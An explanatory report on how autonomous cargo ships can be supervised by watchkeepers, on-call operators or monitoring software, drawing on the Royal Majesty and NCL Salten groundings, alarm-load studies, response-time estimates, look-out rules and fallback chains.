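- The second officer never saw the next buoy, but told the master that he had. He later explained that the GPS showed the ship on track and that perhaps the radar had not reflected the buoy.
- Shortly after 22:10, a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead. Again the second officer took no action.

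The master also checked the ship's position repeatedly by telephoning or visiting the bridge. On each visit he looked at the plotted positions and the map on the radar screen, but both used position data from the same GPS receiver. One loose cable had therefore made several seemingly independent checks fail together, which is known as a common-cause failure. The second officer had set one radar to a 6-mile range. When the ship veered unexpectedly, the master switched on the other radar at a longer range and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away.

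The second officer's explanation for the missing buoy was plausible, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the GPS is badly wrong on one voyage in 1,000, and radar misses a buoy one time in 20 when the ship is on track. A missing buoy then raises the probability that the GPS is wrong to only about 2%. Suppose also that lookouts on a ship that is on track would report unexplained red lights one time in 100. If the two clues are independent, together they raise the probability to about two in three. Each clue is easy to dismiss by itself, so the supervisor has to keep track of them and consider them together.

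The NTSB's probable cause included the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge, poor training by the cruise line, flaws in the system's design and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the clues. The second officer testified to about seven hours' sleep and a two-hour nap before the watch, so lack of sleep is not an obvious explanation.

In RBAT's terms, these officers were active supervisors of the autopilot, and they had lookouts, windows and a second positioning system to help them. An ROC operator could easily have fewer of these aids. A simple program could have caught this fault by reading the mark on the data or by comparing the two positions. The accident cannot show how often officers fail in this way, because officers who notice a bad GPS position and correct the course rarely appear in official reports.

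### The NCL Salten, 2025

In a simpler failure of the watch thirty years later, the 135-metre container ship *NCL Salten* ran ashore at Byneset, near Trondheim in Norway, on 22 May 2025, a few metres from a house. According to *Second Officer Charged in Containership's Grounding Near Norwegian Home* (Schuler, 2025), the ship was making about 16 knots, and the second officer admitted to having fallen asleep while alone on watch. The 16 crew members were unharmed. *Kapteinen erkjenner straffskyld for grunnstøtingen i Trondheim* (NRK, 2026) gives the time of the grounding as 5:06 a.m., about five hours after the captain had gone off watch.

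The ship had a bridge watch alarm meant for this situation. Maritime Danmark's *Flere alvorlige fejl om bord på NCL Salten* reports that a Norwegian Maritime Authority inspection found the alarm was off before and during the grounding. The captain had not switched it on when the ship left port. Levold (2026), in *Kapteinen på «NCL Salten» dømt til 30 dagers betinget fengsel etter grunnstøtinga*, reports that he also took its key with him at midnight, so nobody else could switch it on. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Kapteinen dømt til 30 dagers betinget fengsel etter grunnstøtingen på Byneset* reports that the captain told the court he was occupied with a problem with the ship's cargo and draught during the change of watch and forgot the alarm.

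In August 2026, the court gave the captain a 30-day suspended sentence. It found that he had been inattentive but not consciously reckless. The second officer, who denies negligence, was still awaiting trial.

The *NCL Salten* case shows that a person assigned to watch can fail to do so entirely without anybody knowing. An ROC might be safer in this respect if colleagues share the room, or more dangerous if one person works alone at night and the ship has no crew for an alarm to wake. The case is not evidence of how well people detect faults in automation, because *NCL Salten* was a conventional ship and its second officer was navigating it.

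### Ways to keep the supervisor watching

**Watch alarms.** Under IMO's 2002 performance standard, a bridge watch alarm waits 3 to 12 minutes, depending on its setting, then flashes a light. If nobody presses a button or otherwise resets it within 15 seconds, it sounds on the bridge. If nobody resets it in the next 15 seconds, it also sounds where the captain or a backup officer can hear it. SOLAS requires most ships to have one running whenever they are under way at sea.

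*Grunnstøtingen på Byneset*, in Teknisk Ukeblad, reports the captain's lawyer's argument that *NCL Salten* was going so fast that it could have run aground even with the alarm on. At 16 knots, a ship covers about 1.5 kilometres in 3 minutes and almost 6 kilometres in 12, so the argument depends on the alarm's time setting and on when the officer fell asleep. The alarm would have had a good chance of preventing the grounding if the officer had been asleep for a long time, but little chance if the officer fell asleep only a few minutes before it.

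Watch alarms are used worldwide, but there seems to be no controlled comparison of accident rates with and without them. They also test only whether the watchkeeper is awake. The second officer of the *Royal Majesty* was awake and could have reset one all evening while the ship drifted towards the shoal. An ROC could use a stricter check in which the operator periodically had to give the ship's distance from the next hazard. This would test understanding as well as wakefulness, but it would interrupt the operator.

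**Shorter watches.** Watches on the *Royal Majesty* lasted four hours. In Mackworth's laboratory tests, the decline in vigilance largely disappeared when participants alternated half an hour of monitoring the clock with half an hour of rest. Under European aviation rules, airport security staff should similarly not normally look at X-ray images for more than 20 minutes at a stretch.

Short watches do not make up for lost sleep. In 2022, the cargo ferry *Commodore Goodwill* collided with a fishing boat off Jersey, killing three people. The official investigation found that shift patterns had left the ferry's crew short of sleep and that their attention was five times more likely to lapse at the time (Davies, 2026, *Tired Condor crew's attention was five times more likely to lapse*). The whole roster therefore needs limits, as well as each watch.

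More frequent changes of watch also create more chances for mistakes at handover. The chief officer of the *Royal Majesty* failed to pass on his doubt about the buoy at one change of watch, and the captain of *NCL Salten* forgot the alarm at another. It may be safer to ask for active supervision only when it matters most. An operator's attention has less time to decline during a 40-minute port approach than during a night at sea, and one operator can follow the whole approach.

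More engaging work may help operators stay attentive. Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Molloy reported in 1996 that people caught more automation failures after the automated task had gone back to manual control for ten minutes. Mackworth's participants also kept up their performance better when they were told after each signal whether they had caught it. An ROC could apply both findings by having operators steer regularly, and by inserting simulated faults and promptly telling operators whether they caught them. Airport security similarly projects images of fictitious weapons onto X-rays of real bags. It is still unclear whether either method works for remote ship operators over months of duty, and simulated faults on a live ship would need strong safeguards to keep operators from responding to them for real.

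The extra work should concern the same ship. In the 1993 experiment, people who also had unrelated tasks missed most of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant, and one of the MUNIN operators missed an alarm while doing several things at once.

**Better displays.** Kawashima and colleagues suggest putting the chart next to the display of speed and heading, and adding a view astern. Man and colleagues want displays that show a value's trend as well as its present level, and perhaps vibration to replace some of the lost ship sense. Neither study tested its suggestions. Zhang and colleagues propose a system that estimates the operator's mental state in real time, possibly using brain measurements, and adjusts how much it explains. Showing independent measurements of the same quantity side by side is simpler and may help more with silent failures. The officers of the *Royal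 Majesty* had to remember to compare the positions shown on two separate instruments.

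## Passive supervision: a person responds to alarms

Passive supervision removes the need for a long watch. Until an alarm sounds, the operator can rest, do other work or attend to another ship. The ship's safety then depends on the alarm sounding, and sounding early enough for someone who was thinking about something else to respond.

### From the alarm to the turn

A passive supervisor can prevent an accident only if seven steps all happen in time:

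1. The system detects the trouble.
2. It alerts the operator, over the data link if the operator is ashore.
3. The operator reaches the console.
4. The operator works out what is happening.
5. The operator decides what to do.
6. The operator gives an order or takes the controls.
7. The ship turns, slows or stops.

The order has to come before harm becomes unavoidable. If *t*₁ to *t*₆ are the times that the first six steps take, and *T* is the time from the start of the trouble until no order can prevent harm, then:

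*t*₁ + *t*₂ + *t*₃ + *t*₄ + *t*₅ + *t*₆ < *T*

A ship takes time to turn or stop, so *T* ends before the collision. If *T* is measured to the moment of collision instead, the sum must also include the ship's response time, *t*₇.

Suppose two ships are approaching head-on at 12 knots each. They close at 24 knots, or 0.4 nautical miles a minute. If the alarm sounds when they are 2 nautical miles apart, they will meet in 5 minutes. If the autonomous ship needs 2 minutes to turn clear and the other ship does nothing, the operator has 3 minutes from the alarm to order the turn.

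An operator already in the control room may need about 20 seconds or more to take over, according to studies cited in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, 2025). To estimate the time for an operator who is elsewhere, Wróbel and colleagues surveyed 47 ship's captains. A captain on an ordinary ship resembles an on-call operator because the ship runs without the captain's involvement until the officer on watch calls for help.

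The captains estimated that in an emergency they needed 2.9 minutes on average to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions, with a longest estimate of 10 minutes. For routine calls, the average was 6.1 minutes and the longest estimate was 30 minutes. The table uses the emergency figures for the head-on meeting and adds an assumed 30 seconds to decide and give the order.

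| Operator | Order comes after | Against the 3-minute limit | Distance at which the alarm must sound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the console, 20 seconds | 50 seconds | 2 min 10 s to spare | 1.1 nautical miles |
| On call, average captain | 3 min 24 s | 24 seconds late | 2.2 nautical miles |
| On call, slowest captain | 10 min 30 s | 7 min 30 s late | 5 nautical miles |

A small increase in warning distance would be enough for the average captain, but the slowest would need more than twice as much. Alarms designed for the average will therefore come too late for some captains.

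An operator already at the console may still be slow to take over. In *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, Porathe (2023) asks whether operators need "six seconds or six minutes", and answers that it depends on how complex the situation is and what the operator was doing before. An officer who has followed events from the bridge might be ready in seconds, while an ROC operator who has been busy with another ship will more likely need minutes.

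The captains' times are estimates from memory, and only 37 of them answered every question. The times also include the walk to the bridge, and a remote operator's walk to the console in an ROC could be much shorter. But a colleague on the bridge could explain the problem to the captain, and a remote operator might not have that help. For their most stressful call, captains rated the officer's handover as effective in 27 of 37 cases, but rated the bridge's alarms and messages as effective in only 18 and ineffective in 11. A remote operator might therefore reach the console sooner than a captain reaches the bridge, but take longer to understand the situation.

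In those stressful calls, captains remembered needing 3.1 minutes and having 8.1 available. In their most recent emergencies, the figures were 3.2 and 10.3 minutes. Wróbel and colleagues suggest that captains hurry to every call and learn how urgent it is only when they arrive. More experienced captains did not report being faster.

The margin in both cases came partly from an officer who decided to call early. On an autonomous ship, the alarm system has to determine when to call someone.

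Somebody also has to answer the alarm. Under IMO's standard for bridge watch alarms on conventional ships, if the captain or backup officer does not respond within 90 seconds, the alarm should sound for other crew members who can help, two minutes after the first warning light. At the same pace, the last people called in the head-on example would have one minute to order the turn. An ROC would need to escalate faster or warn earlier, and the ship would still need an automatic response in case nobody answered.

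### Constrained autonomy

Ørnulf Jan Rødseth of the Norwegian research institute SINTEF Ocean made early warning a design requirement. His paper in *Proceedings of the 1st International Conference on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (Lee and Rødseth, 2018) distinguishes partial from constrained autonomy.

Under *partial autonomy*, software handles most situations, but nobody has defined the limits of its abilities. Neither the operator nor the software can predict when the software will need help. The operator has to stay ready to intervene at short notice, so the owner saves little on staff.

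*Constrained autonomy* is the arrangement already described, in which the software works within set limits and alerts the operator before exceeding them. After the alert, the operator has a guaranteed maximum time to respond, which Rødseth calls the *operator command latency*, *T*_OCL. The design must satisfy

*L*(*ŝ*) > *T*_OCL

for every state *ŝ* that needs the operator and that the ship can enter from automatic control. *L*(*ŝ*), the state's lifetime, is how long the ship can safely remain in it without any action from the operator. If an on-call operator may take 10 minutes to respond, every situation that could need the operator has to stay safe for longer than that.

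At 10 knots, the small cargo ship approaching port covers about 3 kilometres in 10 minutes, and it needs more distance to stop. An operator who may take 10 minutes to respond therefore cannot safely be the only supervisor of its speed within 3 kilometres of the dock. Within that distance, the ship needs someone who can respond faster, or another mode of supervision.

Some failures leave almost no time to respond, wherever the operator is. If the rudder jams while the ship is passing another in a narrow channel, an alarm cannot give 10 minutes' warning, so the constraints have to keep the ship out of such places while the operator is on call.

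Rødseth also separates *backup* operators, who have to be called to the controls, from *available* operators, who are at the controls but may be occupied with another ship. Both can be passive supervisors in RBAT's terms, although their response times may differ by minutes. Porathe proposes assigning each operator a readiness level with a maximum response time. The automation could then adjust its behaviour to how much notice the operator on duty needs.

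Constrained autonomy should also make software easier to test. Designers can leave the rarest and least predictable situations to the operator, so testers have fewer combinations to cover. This matters most for software that has learned from examples, because nobody can specify the limits of its abilities in advance.

Designers might set limits on object detection by specifying weather conditions and the size of objects that the system must recognise. For collision avoidance, they might limit the number of nearby ships and their distance. Rødseth considers these limits feasible but says it is not yet clear how easy they will be to identify and implement. He also expects constrained autonomy to help operators keep their situation awareness, but says that neither he nor his team has tested this.

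The requirement also depends on the system detecting when it is near a limit. A limit on distance from the planned track would not have triggered an alarm on the *Royal Majesty*, because its calculated position stayed on the track.

### Helping the operator understand the alarm

Operators spend much of their time finding out why the alarm sounded. *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships* (Porathe, 2021) proposes a "quickly getting into the loop" display that opens automatically with the alarm. It should show at a glance the situation, how the automation interprets it and what the automation plans to do, and it should provide a simple way to override the plan.

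Porathe (2022), in *Remote Monitoring of Autonomous Ships*, outlines the screen an operator would see after an alarm. An icon identifies the problem. For a possible collision, it shows the other ship's type, size and orientation as they would look from the bridge. Next to it are a countdown to when the automation will act and symbols for visibility, wind and current. A short text explains the problem, the relevant collision rule and the planned manoeuvre, and a chart or camera view shows where everything is. The operator can order the manoeuvre without waiting for the countdown.

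In the example, a ship approaching from the port side should give way but has not. The automation will take avoiding action in 36 seconds. That would be far too little time to bring in an on-call operator, and tight even for one at the console. The 2021 paper recommends using the display for decisions 1 to 10 minutes ahead and leaving split-second decisions to the automation.

Porathe also argues that the automation should always have a plan and never hand the ship to an unprepared operator. The 2021 paper cites the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447 as a warning. Ice blocked all three airspeed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots, who were already in the cockpit but failed to understand what was happening. The aircraft hit the sea a little over four minutes later, killing all 228 people on board.

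Porathe points out that the proposed display never opens if the system does not detect a problem. If the system makes the wrong diagnosis, the display shows the wrong information and wastes the operator's time. The camera view may help in that case, because the operator can check the diagnosis against it. Porathe presented the display as an early sketch and had not yet tested it with operators.

A simulator experiment published in 2024 gives some idea of how well people can judge an automated plan at short notice. Seven deck officers each supervised an 80-metre container ship in eight scenarios based on real traffic in a Norwegian fjord, including ferries. When the system identified a possible conflict, it called the officer to the bridge, displayed its proposed route on a chart, and waited one to two minutes before carrying out the manoeuvre. The officer was to intervene only if the plan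 was unsafe or otherwise unsuitable. Experts had judged the plan unsuitable in half of the scenarios.

The officers generally did well in simple situations but less well in complicated ones. In one scenario, all seven correctly took control. In another, five took control although the system's plan was acceptable. Two of these interventions brought the ship too close to another vessel, and the officers did not realise it.

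The officers also differed greatly in how readily they intervened. One intervened in seven of the eight scenarios, catching every bad plan but also overriding three good ones, while another intervened only twice. Officers who felt they understood the system's reasoning were no more accurate than the others, so an operator's confidence may be a poor guide to whether a display works.

Several of those who intervened unnecessarily said they wanted to carry out the manoeuvre sooner. Porathe's option to execute the plan at once might prevent some of these takeovers, but it would not help an operator who misunderstands the traffic.

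The experiment was small, and its participants were new to the system. Because the system's plan was wrong half the time, they had more reason to question it than operators of a mature system would. The system also alerted them every time, so the experiment did not test what happens when the alarm fails.

### Missed alarms and false alarms

Even a good alarm system misses some hazards. If hazards arise once every 500 hours and the system detects 95% of them, it will miss one every 10,000 hours on average, or about every 14 months of continuous operation.

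Designers can make the system more sensitive, but it will then usually produce more false alarms. Suppose a real hazard occurs once every 500 hours, and the system detects every hazard but also gives one false alarm every 10 hours. In 500 hours, the operator will receive about 50 false alarms and one real one, so only about 2% of the alarms will be real.

Even a detector that is rarely wrong can produce mostly false alarms. A system that checks for danger once a minute and gives one false alarm every 10 hours is wrong in only 1 of 600 checks, but most of its alarms are false because real hazards are even rarer.

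In a 1995 experiment by James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton, most participants responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. If almost all of a system's alarms were false, an operator who did the same would ignore almost every alarm, probably including the real one.

The operator would still have good reason to check all 51 alarms. At three minutes each, they would take about two and a half hours out of 500, which is little time to spend on catching a possible collision. A low share of real alarms is tolerable if there are few alarms and the operator can check them quickly. It becomes much more dangerous when alarms arrive faster than anyone can investigate them.

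Earlier alarms also tend to be less accurate, because other ships may change course before the predicted danger arises. The 2024 study used a window of one to two minutes partly for this reason. An on-call operator who needs 10 minutes will have to accept more false alarms, more missed hazards, or both. One compromise is to call the operator to the console early with a low-priority alert and save the full alarm until the danger is clearer.

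A real warning can look much like a false alarm. On the morning of 23 March 2019, the engine control room of the cruise ship *Viking Sky* received 18 alarms for low lubricating oil. The crew acknowledged them, and each cleared within seconds. That afternoon, in a storm off the Norwegian coast, the engines shut down automatically and the ship lost propulsion with 1,373 people on board. It drifted to within about a ship's length of grounding before the crew restored power.

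In an interim report quoted by Porathe, Norwegian investigators found that the oil level was too low for the ship's pitching and rolling. The morning's alarms therefore signalled a real problem, though each seemed to resolve itself. One alarm that drew attention to the pattern might have been more useful than 18 separate ones.

### How many alarms ships produce

The best measurements of alarm load at sea come from Lloyd's Register, a British classification society. For *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry*, Schliemann-Haug, Hemmingsen and Kloch (2025) surveyed 65 watchkeepers on 15 ships and analysed more than 40 million logged events from the engine rooms of 11 of those ships. They chose ships with strong safety records, assuming that problems found there would probably exist elsewhere too.

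On one cruise ship, 163 bridge alarms went off during a passage of 2 hours and 41 minutes through the Strait of Gibraltar, with a peak rate of 74 an hour. The officers, who navigated mostly by looking out of the windows, estimated that there had been 50 to 70. They did not need to follow the alarms closely because they could see the traffic for themselves, but an on-call operator would not have been watching it.

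Engine rooms produced even more alarms. Lloyd's Register's *How the maritime industry can address alarm fatigue* (2025) found that one large cruise ship averaged 105 an hour, although its engineers estimated 22. A standard from the process industries recommends no more than 10 alarms in any 10 minutes. None of the 11 ships met that limit, and the number of alarms in each ship's worst 10 minutes ranged from 21 to 4,691.

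Watchkeepers said about 29% of their most typical alarms required them to act. This is far better than the 2% in the invented example, but there were so many alarms that crews still struggled. One officer told the researchers, "You have to decide between the alarm list and keeping the ship safe." Only 15% of watchkeepers said they never had to accept alarms unread during a major fault or demanding operation.

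Crews' ways of coping with nuisance alarms can create new risks. During one cruise ship's departure, a watchkeeper silenced 34 of 42 observed alarms as repetitive, irrelevant or illogical. On some systems, if an operator silences an alarm without acknowledging it, it will not sound again, even if the problem returns. An operator who silences a nuisance alarm this way can miss a real one later.

An autonomous cargo ship would avoid some of these alarms, such as those from the treatment plant for a spa pool, which alone produced about 97,000 in a year on one cruise ship. But an autonomous ship will also have more sensors and control software than a conventional one, and these can raise alarms too. If one operator is on call for several ships, alarms from different ships can also arrive at the same time.

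Much of the problem seems fixable. On average, the ten most frequent alarms accounted for nearly 39% of a ship's total. Schliemann-Haug and colleagues report that a week of work with one cruise ship's crew dealt with six of the ship's ten most frequent alarms, which had produced about 21% of its total over the previous six months. The owner later fixed the other four, which had produced another 27%. Lloyd's Register found that nuisance alarms often came from poor installation, badly tuned processes or faulty instruments, which crews could often fix without the manufacturer's help.

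### Unattended engine rooms

Ships have used passive supervision in their engine rooms for more than half a century. An engineer can leave the machinery running, go to bed and rely on an alarm in the cabin. IMO's *Recommendation on Safety Measures for Periodically Unattended Machinery Spaces of Cargo Ships* (1971) described how to do this safely.

The recommendation treats alarms and automatic controls as compensation for a watchkeeper who can no longer see, smell, touch or hear the machinery. It assumes that qualified people are available to answer the alarms. It also includes several safeguards that would suit an ROC:

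- Alarms should sound on the bridge, in the engine control room and in the engineers' accommodation.
- A fault in the alarm system should itself raise an alarm.
- Accepting one alarm should not block another.
- When an alarm reaches the bridge, the officer there should be able to see that someone has accepted it and is dealing with the fault.
- The ship should carry enough people to return to continuous watchkeeping if essential alarms or controls fail.

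Binding international rules followed on 1 September 1984, when amendments to SOLAS took effect, according to a U.S. Coast Guard circular. DNV's *Unattended machinery spaces* explains that SOLAS requires a ship with an unattended engine room to be as safe as one with engineers on watch there, including during manoeuvres. Crews must test the essential alarms and sensors regularly, and DNV's surveyors check the records and some of the equipment each year.

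Some national rules are stricter. Canada's *Marine Personnel Regulations* (2023) allow unattended engine rooms if the remote control and monitoring systems pass an inspection at least once a year. For ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, that permission does not apply while they are manoeuvring or in a narrow channel. An engine failure that would be an inconvenience in the open ocean could put a ship aground within minutes in a channel.

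Shipping has long used unattended engine rooms, which shows that it can accept passive supervision for an essential function. But alarms can disturb engineers' rest. Schliemann-Haug and colleagues analysed five ships approved for unattended operation and found that at least one alarm sounded on about 63% of nights, counted from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. The share of nights without an alarm ranged from 6% on the worst ship to 70% on the best.

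IMarEST, the marine engineers' institute, wants IMO to write standards for engine-room alarms that are separate from the rules for bridge alerts, according to Riviera's *Engineroom alarms need dedicated standards*.

The bridge is harder to leave unattended than the engine room. Many engine faults show up in a temperature, pressure or fluid level, and an engineer can set an alarm limit for each. Navigation also depends on what other ships intend to do, which no sensor measures directly. An engineer who answers an alarm can inspect the machine in person, while a remote operator has only the data the ship sends.

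### An unmanned bridge in the open ocean

A project announced in June 2026 would bring the same arrangement to the bridge for part of a voyage. The shipowner Polaris Shipping, the shipbuilder HD Hyundai Heavy Industries, the autonomous navigation company Avikus and the American classification society ABS agreed to study a "conditional unmanned bridge" on an ore carrier with a capacity of 325,000 tonnes (MarineLink, *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge*, 2026). The bridge would be empty only under defined low-risk conditions, such as an open-ocean passage.

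Polaris plans to use data from real crew operations, including human response times, to decide when people have to be on the bridge. These data could be better evidence than the captains' estimates from memory, especially if they include responses from people woken at night, and the slowest times as well as the average. Avikus will define the navigation system and its technical requirements, Hyundai will identify changes to the ship's design, and ABS will assess safety and look for gaps in the current rules.

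Crews have more time to respond to an alarm in the open ocean, where there are fewer ships and more room. But a loaded ore carrier can take several kilometres to stop, so the crew must act earlier than on a smaller ship. If the bridge is empty when the alarm sounds, the officer who arrives will have no colleague there to explain the situation.

Avikus expects this to be the first form of autonomous shipping to reach the market under the MASS Code. The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* describes the project as an early test of whether the technology can reduce working hours as well as improve safety. The project is a concept study, so it offers no evidence yet that an empty bridge is safe.

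### Does standby count as a look-out?

Even if an on-call officer can respond in time, leaving the bridge empty may break the collision regulations (COLREGs), a binding treaty. Rule 5 requires every vessel to "at all times maintain a proper look-out by sight and hearing", and by all other available means that suit the circumstances, so as to make a full appraisal of the situation and the risk of collision.

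On a strict reading, having a person on standby does not satisfy the look-out rule. "Sight and hearing" refers to human senses, and "at all times" means that someone must always be using them. Radar and other instruments supplement the human look-out but do not replace it. A person who starts looking only after an alarm has not been keeping a look-out, and may arrive too late to make the full appraisal that the rule requires.

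The rules on watchkeeping support this reading. The code that accompanies the STCW Convention allows the officer on watch to be the only look-out in daylight if conditions are safe enough, but it still requires one person to be looking. SOLAS expressly allows unattended engine rooms, whereas Rule 5 contains no similar exception for the bridge.

Rule 5 can be read more flexibly, because it places the duty on the vessel and does not say who or what must carry it out. On this reading, software keeps the look-out by continuously monitoring cameras and microphones, which provide sight and sound, while the person on standby supervises the software and responds to its alarms. The rule's purpose is to detect a risk of collision in time, and a system that does this reliably would meet that purpose better than a tired officer who has stopped paying attention.

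On this reading, the quality of the software is decisive. If it cannot recognise a small unlit boat or interpret an unusual sound signal, the ship has no proper look-out while nobody is watching, even if the operator can reach the console in three minutes.

The strict reading fits the ordinary meaning of the words better, and a cautious shipowner would have good reason to follow it until IMO or a court settles the question. The voluntary MASS Code allows software to keep track of a ship's surroundings, but it cannot amend a binding treaty. An ROC operator who continuously watches and listens through the ship's cameras and microphones has a stronger case under either reading, because a person is still using sight and hearing, though remotely.

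## Software supervision: a program monitors and intervenes

A person on watch may stop paying attention, and a person on standby may arrive too late. A program avoids both problems because it can check the small cargo ship's speed every second for a month and order a stop as soon as the ship goes too fast. But it can check only what its designers thought to measure and take only the actions they gave it.

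### From measurement to action

A software supervisor takes its own measurements, compares them with a limit or with each other, and follows a rule for when and how to act. The rule below is for a ship that must stay within 100 metres of its planned track. All the numbers are invented.

```
every second:
    compare the satellite, inertial and radar positions
    if no two of them agree within 50 m:
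        alert the operator
        start the fallback for an unknown position
    else:
        position = average of the ones that agree
        if position has been over 100 m off track for 10 s:
            alert the operator
            hold position
            if the ship is still moving 60 s later:
                start the next fallback
```

The alert is for the operator's information, and the program does not wait for an answer. If it did, this would be passive supervision.

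The 10-second delay keeps one bad reading from stopping the ship, but at 10 knots the ship travels about 51 metres in that time. If it turned at right angles to its track, it would be about 150 metres away when the program acted, and it would need more distance to stop. Designers have to fit both distances inside the safe water. If a narrow channel doesn't have enough room, the program would have to predict where the ship is heading instead of waiting for it to cross a limit.

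The monitoring program also needs to be kept separate from the software it monitors. Kvinnesland and colleagues point out that two programs on one controller can fail together, because one may overwrite the other's memory or take processor time the other needs. On an ordinary controller, a fault in the steering software could therefore also disable the program that monitors it. Some controllers, certified for highly critical systems in other industries, separate programs well enough to prevent this.

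### Simple supervisors

An emergency shutdown system uses its own sensors to monitor the process that the control software runs, rather than the software itself. If a reading such as tank pressure crosses a limit, the system shuts the process down, whether the cause was a coding error or a broken valve. Kvinnesland and colleagues accept that a relatively simple system of this kind can sometimes deal with the critical effects of every possible failure in the software it guards.

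Automatic shutdown works where stopping is safe. On the *Viking Sky*, the automatic shutdown protected the engines from running without oil but left the ship drifting towards the rocks in a storm. Kvinnesland and colleagues make the general point that a device protecting a piece of equipment may cut its power just when the ship needs full power.

The cargo ship's speed limit poses a similar problem. A simple program could measure the ship's speed with its own sensor and cut power to the thrusters if the ship exceeded 5 knots in the harbour. Cutting power does not depend on the failed propulsion software, but it leaves the ship coasting towards the dock. Reversing the thrusters would stop the ship sooner, but only if the failed software still responded to commands. The program could also try excluding one suspect thruster, which would help with only some failures.

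### Advanced supervisors

Suppose a tug is pulling a barge on a long line. An autonomous ship's navigation system identifies them as two separate vessels and steers for the wide gap between them. Its commands arrive on time and are within the allowed range, and the ship follows them exactly. A supervisor that checks the commands detects no fault, and one that checks the distance to each radar echo may not either, because the line does not show up on radar.

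To catch this mistake, the supervisor has to recognise a tow. Kvinnesland and colleagues conclude that a program able to handle every critical failure of an advanced system may need to be equally advanced and work on different principles, or rely on another system that meets both conditions.

If a second advanced system disagrees with the first, the supervisor can detect that something is wrong but cannot determine which system is correct. Slowing down and calling the operator is often the best response, so the extra protection would also cause some unnecessary stops.

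The computer scientist Lui Sha proposed a less demanding arrangement in 2001. A complex controller operates the system within limits from which a simple, thoroughly checked controller could still recover it. If the system approaches those limits, the simple controller takes over and has to keep the system safe, even if it performs less well. On a ship, this protects against the complex controller's mistakes only if the simple controller can locate the danger, which it could not do in the towing example.

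### Satellite and inertial positioning

Ships already check their position by comparing systems that work in different ways. A satellite receiver calculates position from radio signals. An inertial system starts from a known position and measures the ship's accelerations and rotations to work out how far the ship has moved. It needs no outside signal, so a jammer that blocks the receiver's signals does not affect it.

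Its weakness is that small errors grow. If the measured acceleration is off by a constant *b*, the position error after time *t* is roughly ½*bt*². With *b* at 0.001 metres per second squared, about a ten-thousandth of gravity, the error is 1.8 metres after one minute and 180 metres after ten. A program comparing the two positions therefore has to allow a growing difference, and should raise the alarm when

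|*p*_sat − *p*_ins| > *e* + ½*bt*²

where *e* is the receiver's normal error and *t* is the time since the inertial system last started from a known position. If *e* is 10 metres, a sudden 150-metre jump in the satellite position stands out after one minute but not after ten.

Slow errors are harder to detect. The *Royal Majesty* drifted off its track at about half a nautical mile an hour, and a good aircraft inertial system can drift about as fast when uncorrected, so comparing satellite and inertial positions may not show which is wrong. Designers often use the satellite position to correct the inertial one continually. This stops the inertial drift, but a slowly growing satellite error can then pull both positions off together. A third source, such as radar distances to charted landmarks, would help reveal the error.

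With three sources, the program can take a vote. If each source is wrong 1% of the time and the errors are independent, at least two are wrong together about 0.03% of the time. The two wrong positions will rarely match, so the program will usually find no agreement and detect the problem. But if 5% of errors come from a cause that affects all three sources in the same way, all three agree on a wrong position 0.05% of the time, and the program accepts it.

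The choice of sources matters more than their number. If a ship has two satellite receivers and one inertial system, someone transmitting false satellite signals could fool both receivers, which would then outvote the inertial system. Kvinnesland and colleagues warn that even receivers with different designs may respond to unexpected input in the same way, because they have to meet much the same requirements.

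Engineers can build the same function in different ways, which is called *design diversity*, or have the systems solve the problem by different methods, which is called *functional diversity*. Design diversity can catch coding errors and hardware faults, but it does not help if the specification is wrong, because every version will follow it. Evidence also suggests that it catches fewer coding errors than one would hope. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. The versions were mostly very reliable over a million tests, but they failed on the same tests far more often than chance would predict.

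A backup with no diversity can fail at the moment it is needed. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in 1996, had a main inertial unit and a backup running identical software. A value related to the rocket's horizontal speed grew too large for the space the programmers had given it, and both units shut down within a tenth of a second of each other. The flight computer had no working unit to switch to, and the rocket broke up less than a minute after lift-off.

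### Why a ship has no universally safe stop

A train can usually stop on its track and a car can pull over, but a ship that stops its engines keeps moving, first under its own momentum and then with the wind and current. A ship drifting towards a shore half a nautical mile away runs aground in 30 minutes at 1 knot, or 15 minutes at 2 knots.

| Fallback | What it needs | Where it can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
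| Hold position | Power, enough thrusters and a reliable position | Strong wind or current, or a busy traffic lane |
| Drift | Open water | Near shore or other ships |
| Anchor | Suitable depth and seabed, and an anchor that the software or operator can release | Deep water, or cables on the seabed |
| Continue slowly | Steering and working sensors | When the fault is in the sensors or the route |

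Many cargo ships have a single propeller and a rudder, and cannot hold position in much wind. Their options are often to continue, drift or anchor.

The right fallback changes along the route, so somebody has to choose it in advance for each part. Kvinnesland and colleagues ask designers to keep a register of fallback states that lists the voyage phases in which each state is available, the systems it depends on, and limits such as weather, fuel and time. A software supervisor could use the same register to rule out options that the ship's condition or surroundings have made unsafe.

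### The fallback chain

RBAT's method description includes a sample chain for a ship with a remote operator:

1. The navigation system steers clear of the danger.
2. The navigation system holds the ship's position.
3. The operator chooses heading and speed, and the navigation system follows them.
4. The operator orders the ship to hold position.
5. The automation idles the thrusters and waits for the operator.
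6. The operator steers with a joystick through a backup controller on board.
7. The operator controls each thruster separately through a second backup controller.
8. The operator shuts the thrusters down and prepares for anchoring or a tow.

The thrusters give the backup controllers' commands priority over the navigation system's, so a faulty navigation system cannot override the operator. The second backup controller takes priority over the first. The final shutdown has its own communication channel, for use when everything else has failed.

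No single failure gives the ship the benefit of all eight steps. If the ship is fully controllable but the navigation system has picked a bad route, the error is hard to notice. A person or program that notices it can use one of the first four steps. If the error goes unnoticed, the last four are useless because nobody will start them. If the ship has completely lost its position, the failure is obvious, and the last four steps matter most because they do not fully depend on knowing the position. A flood of messages on the ship's network could cause that loss and also block the backup controllers.

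Each step must also deal with the original emergency. Kvinnesland and colleagues give the example of a ship whose positioning system suddenly drives it away from its intended position. If the operator tries to take manual control and fails, the ship is still driving off when the next step begins.

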